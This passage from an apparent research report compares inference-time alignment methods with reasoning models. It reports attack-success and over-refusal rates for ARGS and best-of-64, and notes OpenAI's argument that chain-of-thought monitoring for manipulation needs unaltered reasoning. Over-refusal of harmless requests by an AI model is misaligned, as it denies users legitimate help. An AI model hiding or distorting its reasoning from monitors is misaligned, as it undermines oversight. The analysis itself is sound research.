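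### Academic papers since o1

Academic work on inference-time alignment continued after o1. Fourteen of the papers discussed in the earlier sections date from 2025 or 2026, propose a way to select, revise or steer a language model's answers for preferences or safety without changing that model's weights, and test it. This count excludes pure theory, image generators and methods tested only on questions with an answer key.

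| What the method changes | Papers | Clearly tested on reasoning models | Compared with a reasoning model at equal tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole answers | AdaBoN, Test-Time Preference Optimization, QAlign, DiffPO, LARA, Pathmanathan and Huang's selector | 1 | 0 |
| Tokens or short passages | FaRMA, Xie and colleagues' method, alignment-aware decoding, LLMdoctor, value-filtered decoding, GGRO | 0 | 0 |
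| The start of the chain of thought | SafeThink, Yang and colleagues' trained token | 2 | 0 |

The last column counts the experiments described in earlier sections. The fourteen papers are not a random sample, and probably include too many about reasoning models because this report is about them. Even in a random sample, zero out of fourteen would be compatible with a true share of up to 19%. But if such comparisons were common, at least one should have turned up.

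These papers give several reasons for not changing a model's weights. The developer may not have access to them, as with the API models whose answers DiffPO rewrites. Different users may want different things, or one user may want to balance several goals. Chittepu and colleagues emphasise that safety requirements change, and Lin and Zhang stress that a developer cannot retrain a model for every new failure.

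Their own methods show how far these reasons go. LARA, the method of Chittepu and colleagues, scores each answer by

$$r_\lambda = r - \lambda c$$

where $r$ is the reward for helpfulness, $c$ the predicted harm and $\lambda$ the price of harm. Suppose one answer has a reward of 5 and a harm score of 4, and another has 3 and −1. With $\lambda = 0$, the first answer wins. With $\lambda = 0.6$, the value that LARA chose for the Llama model, the scores are 2.6 and 3.6, so the second wins. If a company decides to tolerate less harm, it only has to find a new $\lambda$ from a small set of prompts. If it decides that a new kind of content is harmful, however, it may have to retrain the model that predicts $c$.

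Having no access to a model's weights is a good reason to select among whole answers, but it often rules out steering individual tokens. Anyone who can request several answers from a closed model can use best-of-N. Lin and Zhang's GGRO, however, has to insert tokens while the model is writing, which requires control over decoding that commercial APIs seldom give.

A reasoning model could also meet several of these needs if its prompt included the user's preferences or the latest rules. Neither paper includes that baseline in its main comparison, so the results do not show whether a developer with a reasoning model needs a separate decoding method.

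### How each family fared

The precursor reading is largely right for best-of-N. Developers documented using it to produce training data, and it still improved reasoning models when developers added it at inference time. It also remains hard to beat in academic tests. The table adds refusals, helpfulness and accuracy to the attack success rates given earlier for Lin and Zhang's tests on Llama 3.1 8B. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored helpfulness.

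| | Attack success (%) | Harmless requests refused (%) | Helpfulness score | MMLU-Pro accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 54.0 | 6.0 | 8.03 | 44.1 |
| ARGS, token by token | 43.1 | 4.0 | 8.12 | 51.4 |
| Best-of-64 | 34.3 | 0.4 | 8.67 | 52.5 |

Best-of-64 lowered both attack success and over-refusal, but it required generating 64 answers per request. Longer reasoning did not lower both for any of the four models that Ri and colleagues tested.

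Token-level guidance comes closest to a dead end, at least for the leading models. None of the developers' accounts above describes using it to build a reasoning model. When Chittepu and colleagues tested three token-level methods using their reward and cost models, all three reduced harm but scored below the fine-tuned starting model on helpfulness. ARGS did better in Lin and Zhang's tests, where it came close to best-of-64 on MMLU-Pro. Lin and Zhang used a stronger reward model and a generator that already followed instructions well, so the method may depend heavily on both.

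Another reason not to steer the chain of thought towards preferred text is that OpenAI wanted to monitor it for signs of manipulation. OpenAI argued that this works only if the chain shows the model's reasoning unaltered. It therefore ruled out training user preferences or policy compliance into the chain, although deliberative alignment later trained models on chains that cite safety rules. A reward model that adjusted every reasoning token would interfere with monitoring in much the same way as training preferences into the chain.

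Tree search failed as a training method at DeepSeek, and Moonshot did not use it. OpenAI at least drew ideas from it, through Brown's work on games. Whether it is useful at inference time is still an open question, since DeepSeek reports that search can help when a good value model is available.

Self-critique resembles learned reasoning most closely, but there is little evidence of direct borrowing. *DeepSeek-R1* cites SELF-REFINE and SCoRe as related work and contrasts its approach with them. R1-Zero had no examples of reflection to copy. For DeepSeek-R1, however, DeepSeek chose starting examples that included reflection and verification, had people rewrite some of them in a conversational first-person style, and used a language model to produce more. DeepSeek warns that the vivid reasoning users see mainly reflects these choices. Part of the self-critique in DeepSeek-R1's visible reasoning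 therefore came from examples written for the purpose, much as earlier researchers had written prompts asking models to check their work.
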